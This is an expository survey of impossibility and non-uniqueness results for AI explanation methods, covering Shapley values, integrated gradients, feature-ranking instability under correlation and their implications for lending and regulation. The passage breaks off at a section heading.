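# Impossibility results for explanation criteria and what they imply for interpretability standards

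## What explanations of AI models are and what an impossibility theorem shows

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces its outputs, in a form that a person can follow. Most modern models need explaining because they are made by training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply these explanations. Its researchers mostly work on models that already exist, so their methods are called "post-hoc". The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that large language models have no known form this simple, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

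People who build, audit or regulate AI models want an explanation to be accurate, short enough to read, the same from one training run to the next, and useful for the task at hand. Theorems and experiments show that no method can satisfy certain of these criteria together, and that many conflicting explanations can satisfy others.

### The main kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in the model's output. Suppose a bank's model puts one loan applicant's chance of repaying at 60 percent and a typical applicant's at 80. An attribution might assign 12 points of the 20-point difference to the applicant's ratio of debt to income, 5 to annual income and 3 to a missed payment. The typical applicant is the baseline, the reference input against which the method compares the case. Such numbers have legal uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold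 and Rhoads, 2026) discusses credit models whose top-ranked feature becomes the main reason in the notice that American lenders send to people they refuse.

A selected rationale names a subset of the features as the grounds for the output, without giving numbers. The refusal letter might list the debt ratio and the missed payment and omit the other eighteen fields on the form. Everyday explanations are much the same. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt cites psychological research showing that people pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number.

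A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the model's decision would have been different. For example, the model would have approved a loan if the applicant's debt ratio had been 35 percent instead of 45. Some counterfactuals are true of the model but do not help the applicant, such as one stating that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been ten years younger. This counterfactual does not offer recourse, which is a change that a person can make to obtain a different decision.

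Other explanations concern the inside of a neural network, the layers of simple computing units behind most current AI. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that reproduces a behaviour of the whole. An engineer might find that forty units out of many thousands still produce a refusal after every recent default, even with the rest of the network switched off. A more ambitious explanation, called a mechanistic interpretation, consists of a human-readable algorithm and a mapping from each of its steps to the part of the network that carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives the example of a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes the function XOR, whose output is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ. One candidate algorithm computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then subtracts the second result from the first.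 The mapping identifies the units that carry each intermediate result.

### Who asks for explanations

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish developers, operators, validators and the subjects of decisions. In the bank, a developer wants to know which part of the model causes a fault and how to repair it. The loan officer, an operator, wants to know whether to rely on a particular score. A validator, such as an auditor or compliance officer, asks whether the model treats groups of applicants fairly and meets the rules. The applicant asks why the bank refused and what would change its answer. Dhar and colleagues match circuits to developers, and counterfactuals to the other three groups. Tracing a circuit requires access to the model's internals, but someone who can only submit applications and read the scores can still search for counterfactuals.

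*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a list that separates regulators from users, developers, deployers and affected parties. A regulator has to judge many banks by one rule and needs evidence that will stand up in a dispute. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality this involves can conflict with end users' desire for simplicity and developers' desire for efficiency. Even a perfect account of the model would not suit everyone. Mittelstadt notes that a list of every factor behind a score may help with debugging or satisfy a legal duty but be useless to an applicant who wants to know what in their financial history mattered most. *GFGE* (2026) concludes more generally that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

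Current practice seems to favor the developer's questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. About 53 percent had used them to debug models, and under 9 percent mentioned regulatory compliance. The sample is small, but the results fit the history of the field.

### Criteria and axioms

A criterion is a property that an explanation, or the method that produces it, must have to be acceptable. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents what the model does. Stability means that retraining the model on the same data does not change the explanation, and robustness means that a small change in the input changes the explanation only a little. Theorists often call a precisely stated criterion an axiom, and they have proposed axioms for attributions and, more recently, for mechanistic interpretations.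 Unlike an axiom of geometry, which is taken to be true, an axiom for explanations is a requirement that its proposer must justify.

Papers also use the same terms differently. Mittelstadt uses "stability" for what the last paragraph called robustness. "Completeness" usually means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, but Moshkovitz and colleagues use it to mean that an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour, and Caraker and colleagues use it to mean that a ranking of features has no ties. Many papers never define their terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 percent contained any formal definition of an explainability objective. The model's answers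 agreed with the researchers' own in 88 percent of 25 spot checks. A theorem is proved for an exact definition of "faithful" or "stable", so a reader who has another definition in mind has to check whether the proof still works.

### The form of an impossibility theorem

An explanation method E assigns an explanation E(f) to every model f in a class M. An impossibility theorem states that no such method can meet conditions A, B and C together over the whole of M. Any method that meets A and B must therefore violate C somewhere in the class, either on a single model or in how it treats several. The theorem applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet, so experiments on existing methods could not establish it. However, A and B may be compatible with each other, and a method that fails somewhere in M may do well on most of the models that people use.

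The standard example of an impossibility theorem comes from voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no such procedure can at once accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a ranking (ties allowed), respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options solely by how voters rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

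Majority voting works well for many electorates, but a single combination of ballots is enough to disqualify it under Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example of three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the collective preference is circular.

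Impossibility results about explanations resemble Arrow's theorem in form but do not follow from it. Caraker and colleagues looked for a theorem underlying both Arrow's result and their own and found only a trivial one. Arrow's procedure takes all the voters' rankings at once, whereas an explanation method takes one model at a time.

An impossibility proof does not have to define every condition fully, because a condition cannot be met if a necessary part of it cannot be met. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) do not define what makes an explanation interpretable to humans. They assume only that it must be short, and prove that this requirement conflicts with their other conditions.

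### Ways out

Every impossibility theorem leaves four ways to avoid its conclusion: drop a condition, weaken one, restrict the class of models, or change what the method reports. Arrow's theorem illustrates the trade-offs these options involve.

The bluntest way around an impossibility theorem is to drop one of its conditions. The Borda count gives each option points for its place on every ballot, so it drops the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on the others. Voters can then manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, with three voters and four candidates, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the one voter who favours A moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

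How much it helps to weaken a condition depends on the theorem. If Arrow's demand for a consistent collective ranking is relaxed to cover only strict preferences and not ties, the only additional procedures allowed give every member of some group of voters a veto, which few people would consider an improvement. Weakening seems to help more with the fairness theorems, which concern conflicting definitions of fair treatment. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that a large set of models can satisfy the conditions once they are relaxed slightly.

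Requiring the criteria to hold only for a restricted class of cases guarantees less, but it can make them possible to satisfy together. For example, majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and everyone judges the options along one common scale, liking them less the further they lie from a personal favourite. An impossibility theorem about explanations may likewise not hold for linear models, or for data whose features are unrelated to one another. Such a restriction helps a bank that can choose its model, but not an auditor who has to examine a model outside the restricted class.

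Finally, the method can report something else. Caraker and colleagues propose reporting a tie between features that a model can use interchangeably. This gives up a total ranking, one that orders every pair of features, so it is close to weakening a condition. Arrow's conditions already allow ties, so ties do not avoid his impossibility result, but more detailed ballots can. If an odd number of voters grade the options as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", then ordering the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. However, the voters need to mean roughly the same thing by "good".

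The mathematics does not determine which of these to choose. Arrow called his conditions value judgments. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness because they think most applications need both good performance and readable explanations. Someone who runs a model where a mistaken explanation is dangerous could accept their proof and still prefer a model that performs less well.

### Different kinds of negative result

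Not all discouraging results about explanations have this form. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort negative results from across the field by mechanism. Their categories are trade-offs, which include Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorems; indistinguishability, where the available observations cannot separate rival hypotheses; intractability, where finding the answer would take too much computation; and the limits of deduction and of induction. A similar division works for explanations, with one addition.

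An incompatibility result is a proof that no explanation method meets every criterion in a stated set. Such results follow the pattern of Arrow's theorem.

A non-uniqueness result shows, by proof or experiment, that several conflicting explanations meet the same criteria. In the XOR network, "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" describe different steps that lead to identical outputs, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which steps the network takes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two interpretations as conflicting if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Its experiments found many conflicting interpretations that passed even strict causal tests.

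An uninformativeness result proves that meeting the criteria does not settle the question the explanation was meant to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues give an informal example in which a heat map over a mammogram correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found, but adds nothing about risk, diagnosis or what to do next. The map is accurate, and no other explanation competes with it. A theorem of this type shows more generally that an explanation can satisfy every criterion on the list while the answer to the question could still be either yes or no.

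Some limits depend on the resources and access available to the person seeking an explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains a proposition that no post-hoc method can certify, from a model's outputs alone, that its explanations are fair. As worded, this applies to an auditor who sees only the outputs. The case of an auditor who can also inspect the network needs a separate analysis.

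Confusing these results leads to bad policy because they call for different and sometimes opposite remedies. Adding a criterion can help with non-uniqueness by eliminating some of the rival explanations, but it cannot help with incompatibility, where no method can meet all the existing criteria. A regulator who mistakes non-uniqueness for incompatibility and deletes a criterion will admit even more rivals, and the party doing the explaining can then pick the most convenient one. In Mittelstadt's example, a law school giving a single explanation of its admissions model could highlight ethnicity, exam results or grades. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a method that shows all the equally good explanations, whereas current methods report an arbitrary one. That would help against selective reporting but not against uninformativeness, where all the explanations may agree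 and still leave the question open, so regulators have to require other evidence. A regulator who mistakes a limit of access for an incompatibility may abandon a requirement that a right of inspection would have made possible to meet.

A cruder error is to conclude from "no method meets all these conditions" that explanation is impossible, and therefore that rules requiring it are pointless. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that people have misread the fairness theorems as proof that fairness itself is impossible, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) warns against reading its own results that way. Similarly, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. His critics replied that no voting procedure should have to meet all of Arrow's conditions.

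*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) suggests that some current regulatory proposals implicitly require something mathematically impossible. Its theorem rules out combining unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible explanation error, so this criticism applies only to a rule that requires all three. Suzuki and Wang advise governments to assume that explanations will never be completely faithful, meaning that they will never capture a system's whole behaviour. A law that requires a bank to give the true reasons for one refusal demands far less, and their theorem does not establish whether the bank can provide them.

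## Attribution axioms and what attributions fail to reveal

Researchers usually justify an attribution method by the axioms it satisfies. Shapley values and integrated gradients, the two best-known methods of this kind, divide a model's output among its input features. Lenders and doctors often want to know how changing an input would change the output, such as whether a higher income would raise a score, and the axioms do not guarantee that attributions will show this.

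### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn something together should divide it. For a model, the players are the input features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others take baseline values. Shapley's method follows from four axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Symmetry gives two features equal attributions if adding either one to any set of the remaining features changes v by the same amount. A feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero. Linearity makes the attribution for a sum of two models the sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity suits voting models. For example, if a bank uses a weighted average of several scores, the attributions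 for that average should be the same weighted average of the attributions for each score.

The formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could switch the features from baseline to actual values.

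Suppose a scoring model gives 10 points for a permanent job, 20 for a clean payment record and another 30 for having both. The applicant has both and the baseline applicant has neither. If we add the job first, it contributes 10 points and the payment record contributes 50. If we add the payment record first, it contributes 20 and the job contributes 40. The averages are 25 for the job and 35 for the payment record, which add up to the full 60.

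The same example shows why no other method satisfies all four axioms. The score is the sum of three parts, one for the job, one for the record and one for the pair. In each of the first two parts, one feature has no effect and gets zero, so completeness gives all the points to the other. In the third part, the features are interchangeable, so they must split the 30 points equally. Linearity then fixes the totals at 10 + 15 and 20 + 15. The argument works for any number of features because every v breaks down in exactly one way into such parts, one for each group of features.

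This uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen v. SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values, normally fills in the missing features with values from many other people instead of one baseline applicant. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. One draws the missing values from the whole population, and the other only from people who share the applicant's values on the features already fixed. Each way defines a different v, so the same applicant can get different Shapley values from each.

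### Integrated gradients

Shapley values depend only on what happens when features switch between baseline and actual values. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also use the values in between. They follow the model along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline to the input. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. Integrated gradients are linear and give zero to unused features. They are also complete if the model is smooth enough along the line, although the original paper claimed completeness more broadly than it holds.

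These three properties do not determine a single method. Suppose a model computes f = x₁ × x₂², and both features are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the features are interchangeable under Shapley values and each gets 1/2. Integrated gradients assign 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second, because the output rises more steeply with x₂ along the straight line from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy. Shapley values have a uniqueness theorem too, so a developer could cite one to support either attribution.

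### Why the attribution can leave local behaviour open

An applicant seeking recourse wants to know what the model would do if a feature were slightly higher or lower. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether a complete and linear attribution can answer such questions. They treat the user as testing a hypothesis. For example, the two candidates might be that the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's current income. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the attributions to choose between the two.

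A test's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that show the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models that show the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, while a rule that always answers "rises" scores 1 on specificity and 0 on sensitivity. According to the theorem, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for every test based on a complete and linear attribution, so no such test beats guessing.

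The smallest case has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is f(t) = t. Model B rises with slope 2 until t = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2 to 1 at t = 1. Both models go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. At the input, however, A is rising and B is falling. Someone who sees only the attribution must guess "rising" with the same probability q for both models, so the guess is right with probability q for A and 1 − q for B. Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the models either, because B's slope is 2 for the first three quarters of the path and −2 for the last quarter, which averages to 1, the same as A's slope.

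An attribution of zero is also unreliable evidence that a feature has no effect. A model that climbs with slope 2 to t = 0.5 and then returns to 0 at t = 1 gets an attribution of 0, even though its output is changing at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistaken inference in a study of clinical trials, in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

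The general proof extends the construction of model B. Given any behaviour for the feature in a window around its current value, and any number φ, we can build a model that ignores the other features, follows the given behaviour inside the window and continues as a straight line on one side of it. By linearity, the attribution depends only on this one-feature function. By completeness, the attribution equals the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. Changing the line's slope changes that average but nothing inside the window, so some slope makes the attribution exactly φ. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any attribution.

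This construction assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the window and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the constructed ones. The first assumption nearly always holds, since a black image, for example, is far from most photographs. Moderately large neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, satisfy the second, because such networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. Linear models do not satisfy it, and the common attribution methods recover their behaviour correctly. The proof requires linearity only for models that are sums of one-feature functions, a mild condition met by any method that satisfies completeness, full linearity and zero attribution for unused features. It covers the version of SHAP that draws missing values from the whole population. Bilodeau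 and colleagues expect a similar result for the other version but have not proved it.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can be uninformative. An appendix to their paper proves that Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem would apply to nothing if no method did. Caraker and colleagues, whose own theorem concerns rankings that change on retraining, therefore misread the result when they describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

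An attribution of 1 correctly describes how far the feature moved the output from the baseline in both model A and model B. Defenders of Shapley values can fairly say that the method was never meant to predict the effect of small changes, but they must then accept that a bank cannot use the attributions to tell an applicant what to change.

### Experiments, and asking the model directly

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem arises. For one very simple family of models, f(t) = atⁿ − t with a drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that under suitable baselines the sign of a complete attribution disagrees with the slope at t = 1 more than a quarter of the time. This family is far too small for the main theorem to apply.

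They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For a sample of test cases, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby outputs). On images, every method performed close to chance. The experiments interpreted attributions by their sign and size, so a subtler interpretation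 might do better on particular models.

The gradient does well because, for a small enough change in a feature, the slope at the input shows whether the output will respond noticeably. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test using this slope can then always be right. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes because they also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the input. For larger changes, the gradient is unreliable too.

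Their remedy is to state the end task precisely and then query the model. An applicant who wants to know whether another 2,000 dollars of income would help can have the bank enter the higher figure and read off the score. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, an auditor can vary that feature at random and check whether the output changes. This works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can vary, since otherwise the test could miss a narrow spike between the values tried.

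The number of queries needed depends heavily on the number of features. In one of their examples, an auditor checks whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a model's reading of an X-ray. With a steepness limit of 1, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in the pixels changes the output by 1 percent. The test detects such an effect more than nine times out of ten and raises no false alarms. A single pixel would need fewer than a dozen queries, but the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Direct queries therefore work well for narrow questions, but they are a poor substitute for a general account of the model.

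### Completeness against dependence on the slopes alone

Completeness also conflicts with a common intuition about attributions. Suppose that throughout some range of incomes and debts, a model's output is 3 times income plus debt. It seems natural that everyone in this range should get the same account of which feature matters more. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence on the input. For a piecewise linear model, it means that attributions depend only on the slopes and constant of the piece containing the input, not on where the input lies within that piece.

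They prove that no attribution method has both this property and completeness. Their version of completeness is weaker than the usual one, since it requires only that some fixed rule, such as adding up the attributions, recover the output from the attributions and the input. With a single feature, each piece has the form wt + b, and the attribution is one number. One number cannot record both w and b, so two different lines receive the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution and t would then have to return the same output for both lines throughout the piece, but different lines meet in at most one point. The same argument applies to D features, where each piece has D + 1 parameters and the attribution has D numbers. Strictly, the proof also needs the attributions to vary continuously with the parameters, because a sufficiently irregular function can encode two numbers in one.

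When the method compares the input with a baseline, the conflict generally remains, but it disappears if the network has no constants or if the input lies on the same linear piece as its baseline, as it always does in a fully linear model.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a model of two features that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give these results for three inputs on the second piece:

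| Input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The ranking still reverses because a larger share of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the first piece, where x₂ matters more. An applicant comparing explanations with a neighbour would find this confusing, even though both sets of numbers add up correctly.

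They resolve this by reporting more than one number per feature. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of each input and each internal constant multiplied by the output's slope with respect to it. These "full gradients" are complete and depend only on the linear piece containing the input. For the function 1 − max(0, 1 − t) at t = 2, the output is 1 and the slope is 0. Full gradients assign the whole output to the constant 1 outside the max and nothing to the input.

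Full gradients are hard to read because a large network has a great many internal constants, and few users could do anything with a list of them. For image models, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore compress the full gradients into a single picture, which they call FullGrad. It did better than its rivals on their two main tests, but they acknowledge that it is an approximation. They also acknowledge that, unlike the full list, it cannot have both properties, because it is an ordinary attribution and the theorem applies to it.

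### Credit for features that play no part in the decision

Another complaint about Shapley values is that they can give credit to a feature the decision did not need. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee.

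One of their examples is the function (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃), which could describe a lending rule. The bank approves applicants with a job (x₁) if their income is high enough (x₂), and applicants without a job if they have a guarantor (x₃). It refuses an applicant who has a job, a low income and a guarantor. The job and the low income alone guarantee the refusal, and no other smallest sufficient set exists, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

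To compute the guarantor's Shapley value, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are fixed and the others are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Features already fixed | v without guarantor | v with guarantor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Job | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Income | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Job and income | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted differences add up to 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. The job gets −1/4 and the income −3/8, so the three values sum to −1/2, the correct difference between an output of 0 and an average of 1/2. The opposite error also occurs. If the applicant's income is high enough, the bank approves, and the job is relevant because job and income together are a smallest sufficient set, but the job's Shapley value is 0.

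Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67 percent of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input, and in about 62 percent an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for some input. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for any number of features from three up, some functions have an irrelevant feature with a nonzero value. Once v is fixed, only one method satisfies Shapley's four axioms, so a single counterexample shows that no method can satisfy them for this choice of v and also give zero to exactly the irrelevant features.

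Whether this makes Shapley values "inadequate" depends on the definition of relevance. They still satisfy the axiom about unused features, since the model does use the guarantor for applicants without a job. The guarantor even has some bearing on this applicant, who could lose the job and still get the loan, but only because of the guarantor. A Shapley value averages over such possibilities, while relevance concerns only what was needed for the actual decision. An explanation of a refusal should probably identify what was needed for that refusal. If so, a lender who presents Shapley values as the reasons for it is making a mistake.

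The problem goes away if v(S) is instead 1 when fixing the features in S settles the decision and 0 when it does not. Shapley's formula then gives 1/2 to the job, 1/2 to the income and 0 to the guarantor, and in general it gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features. The attributions now always add up to 1 instead of the difference in output. They may also be slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding relevance is NP-complete for one important class of Boolean circuits, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist for any measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features.

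### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The methods so far disagree partly because they evaluate the model at different inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods each fit a simple linear model g to the complex model f over some neighbourhood of the input and report the coefficients of g. The plain gradient uses points vanishingly close to the input, SmoothGrad uses points from a wider region around it, and integrated gradients uses points on the line between the input and the baseline. LIME and SHAP's standard estimator use copies of the input with some features switched off. The methods also differ in whether they fit g to the model's outputs or its slopes.

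They define the distance between f and the simple models as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. Their theorem shows that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error is at least this distance in some other neighbourhood. Because the explanation is itself a simple model, it must err by at least this distance at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

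Every straight line differs from Model B by at least 0.375 somewhere between 0 and 1. The line 3 − 2t, which matches the model's value and slope at the input, is exact from 0.75 to 1 but wrong by 3 at the baseline. The line t, which corresponds to the attribution of 1, is exact at the baseline and the input but wrong by 0.75 at t = 0.75. Neither is the better explanation until someone specifies which inputs matter.

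If f is a simple model, the distance is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. Han and colleagues use this exception to test explanation methods. A method should recover the model when the model is linear. With continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass because they return the model's weights. The usual forms of integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is a contribution to the output, not a slope.

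This theorem is weaker than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues in an important respect. It guarantees a failure somewhere, possibly among inputs that nobody cares about, whereas theirs shows that complete and linear methods can fail in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

### When an attribution narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues have since extended this line of work beyond complete and linear methods. They consider a person who knows only that a model belongs to some class and what it outputs for one input. Many models fit this knowledge, and an explanation should rule some of them out. They call an explanation informative only if the remaining set of models has lower Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory of how flexible a set of models is, based on how well it can fit randomly labelled data. An explanation that merely repeats the output is perfectly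 faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no models beyond those the person could already exclude.

By this measure, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an applicant depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, other applicants almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore treat the other applicants in any way and still produce the same SHAP values. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, at least when the test uses enough data points.

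The same negative result holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. This is more surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such models exactly. If the function can jump between two slightly different incomes, the contribution at one gives no information about the contribution at the other.

Gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, but become informative once both the slope and its rate of change have known limits. This is consistent with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients can detect sensitivity to very small changes, because that proof concerns behaviour at the input itself, while Günther and colleagues study what the explanation implies for other cases. Even an uninformative gradient correctly gives the slope at the input. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at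 all, however slightly. Günther and colleagues suspect that useful explanations for every input exist only if the model is already simple, but they have proved this only for particular methods and classes of models.

They also suggest attaching a guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly between neighbouring inputs. They call this local stability, although it has nothing to do with retraining. The bank would report the slope of the score with respect to income, a range around the applicant's data, and a limit on how fast the slopes change within that range. With this addition, gradient explanations are informative for every differentiable model whose slopes have a known bound, including models for which the gradient alone is not informative. The applicant could then estimate how a modest raise would change the score. But the guarantee covers many inputs, so neither the applicant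 nor an auditor can verify it from the explanation of a single decision.

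## Stability, recourse and counterfactual criteria that exclude one another

Bilodeau and colleagues studied attributions that satisfy their axioms but still leave a question unanswered. Some other sets of criteria conflict, so no explanation can satisfy every criterion in the set. Such incompatibility results exist for rankings of correlated features, attributions meant to show people how to obtain a different decision, and counterfactual explanations.

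### Ranking features that carry the same information

A bank's data usually contain features that rise and fall together, such as income and savings. Either one gives a model much the same information, so two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and total at once.

A global attribution summarizes each feature's contribution over many cases, for example as the average size of its Shapley values. A ranking of features is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger global attribution in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure can produce. It is total if, for any two features, it puts exactly one above the other.

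The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which means that training can produce one model in which income has the larger attribution and another in which savings does. Suppose that some ranking meets all three conditions. Because it is total, it must rank one of the two features above the other, say income above savings, and stability requires the same order for every model. But in some model savings has the larger attribution, and a ranking faithful to that model must put savings above income, which is a contradiction.

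The Rashomon property holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and a model gives them unequal attributions. If the features are income and savings, swapping these two inputs produces a new model that is exactly as accurate but has the two attributions reversed. If the training procedure treats all columns of the data alike, each order comes up half the time. A stable and total ranking therefore contradicts half of the models whichever feature it puts first, so requiring faithfulness to most models instead of all of them does not avoid the impossibility.

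The conflict requires features to be about equally important as well as correlated, although the subtitle of the paper by Caraker and colleagues mentions only collinearity, another word for correlation. They trained 50 models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumour. For each pair of features, they computed a flip rate, which is the share of models that put the two in the less common order of importance. Two measurements of the largest cell nuclei, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their flip rate was 48 percent, close to a coin toss. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of 2 percent. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none of them was unstable.

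### How far one model favours one feature

The size of the distortion depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting, which is popular for tabular data such as credit files, builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, it uses up most of the information that income shares with savings, and later trees have less reason to use savings. Under simplifying assumptions, T trees split on the first feature T/(2 − ρ²) times and on the other (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) times, where ρ is the correlation. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, their ratio is

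1/(1 − ρ²).

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 74 splits on income and 26 on savings, a ratio of 2.78. A reader would conclude that income matters almost three times as much as savings, although another training run could reverse their ranking.

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratios measured in real models ran from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. One reason is that a single split captures only about 64 percent of the variation in a normally distributed feature, so the first tree leaves more variation uncaptured than the formula assumes. In trees three levels deep, the ratio barely depended on the correlation. Caraker and colleagues describe their formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but even that seems to overstate its accuracy for deeper trees.

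The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. This removes the exaggeration, but the incompatibility remains because the order of two nearly equal numbers still depends on chance.

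### How often rankings change

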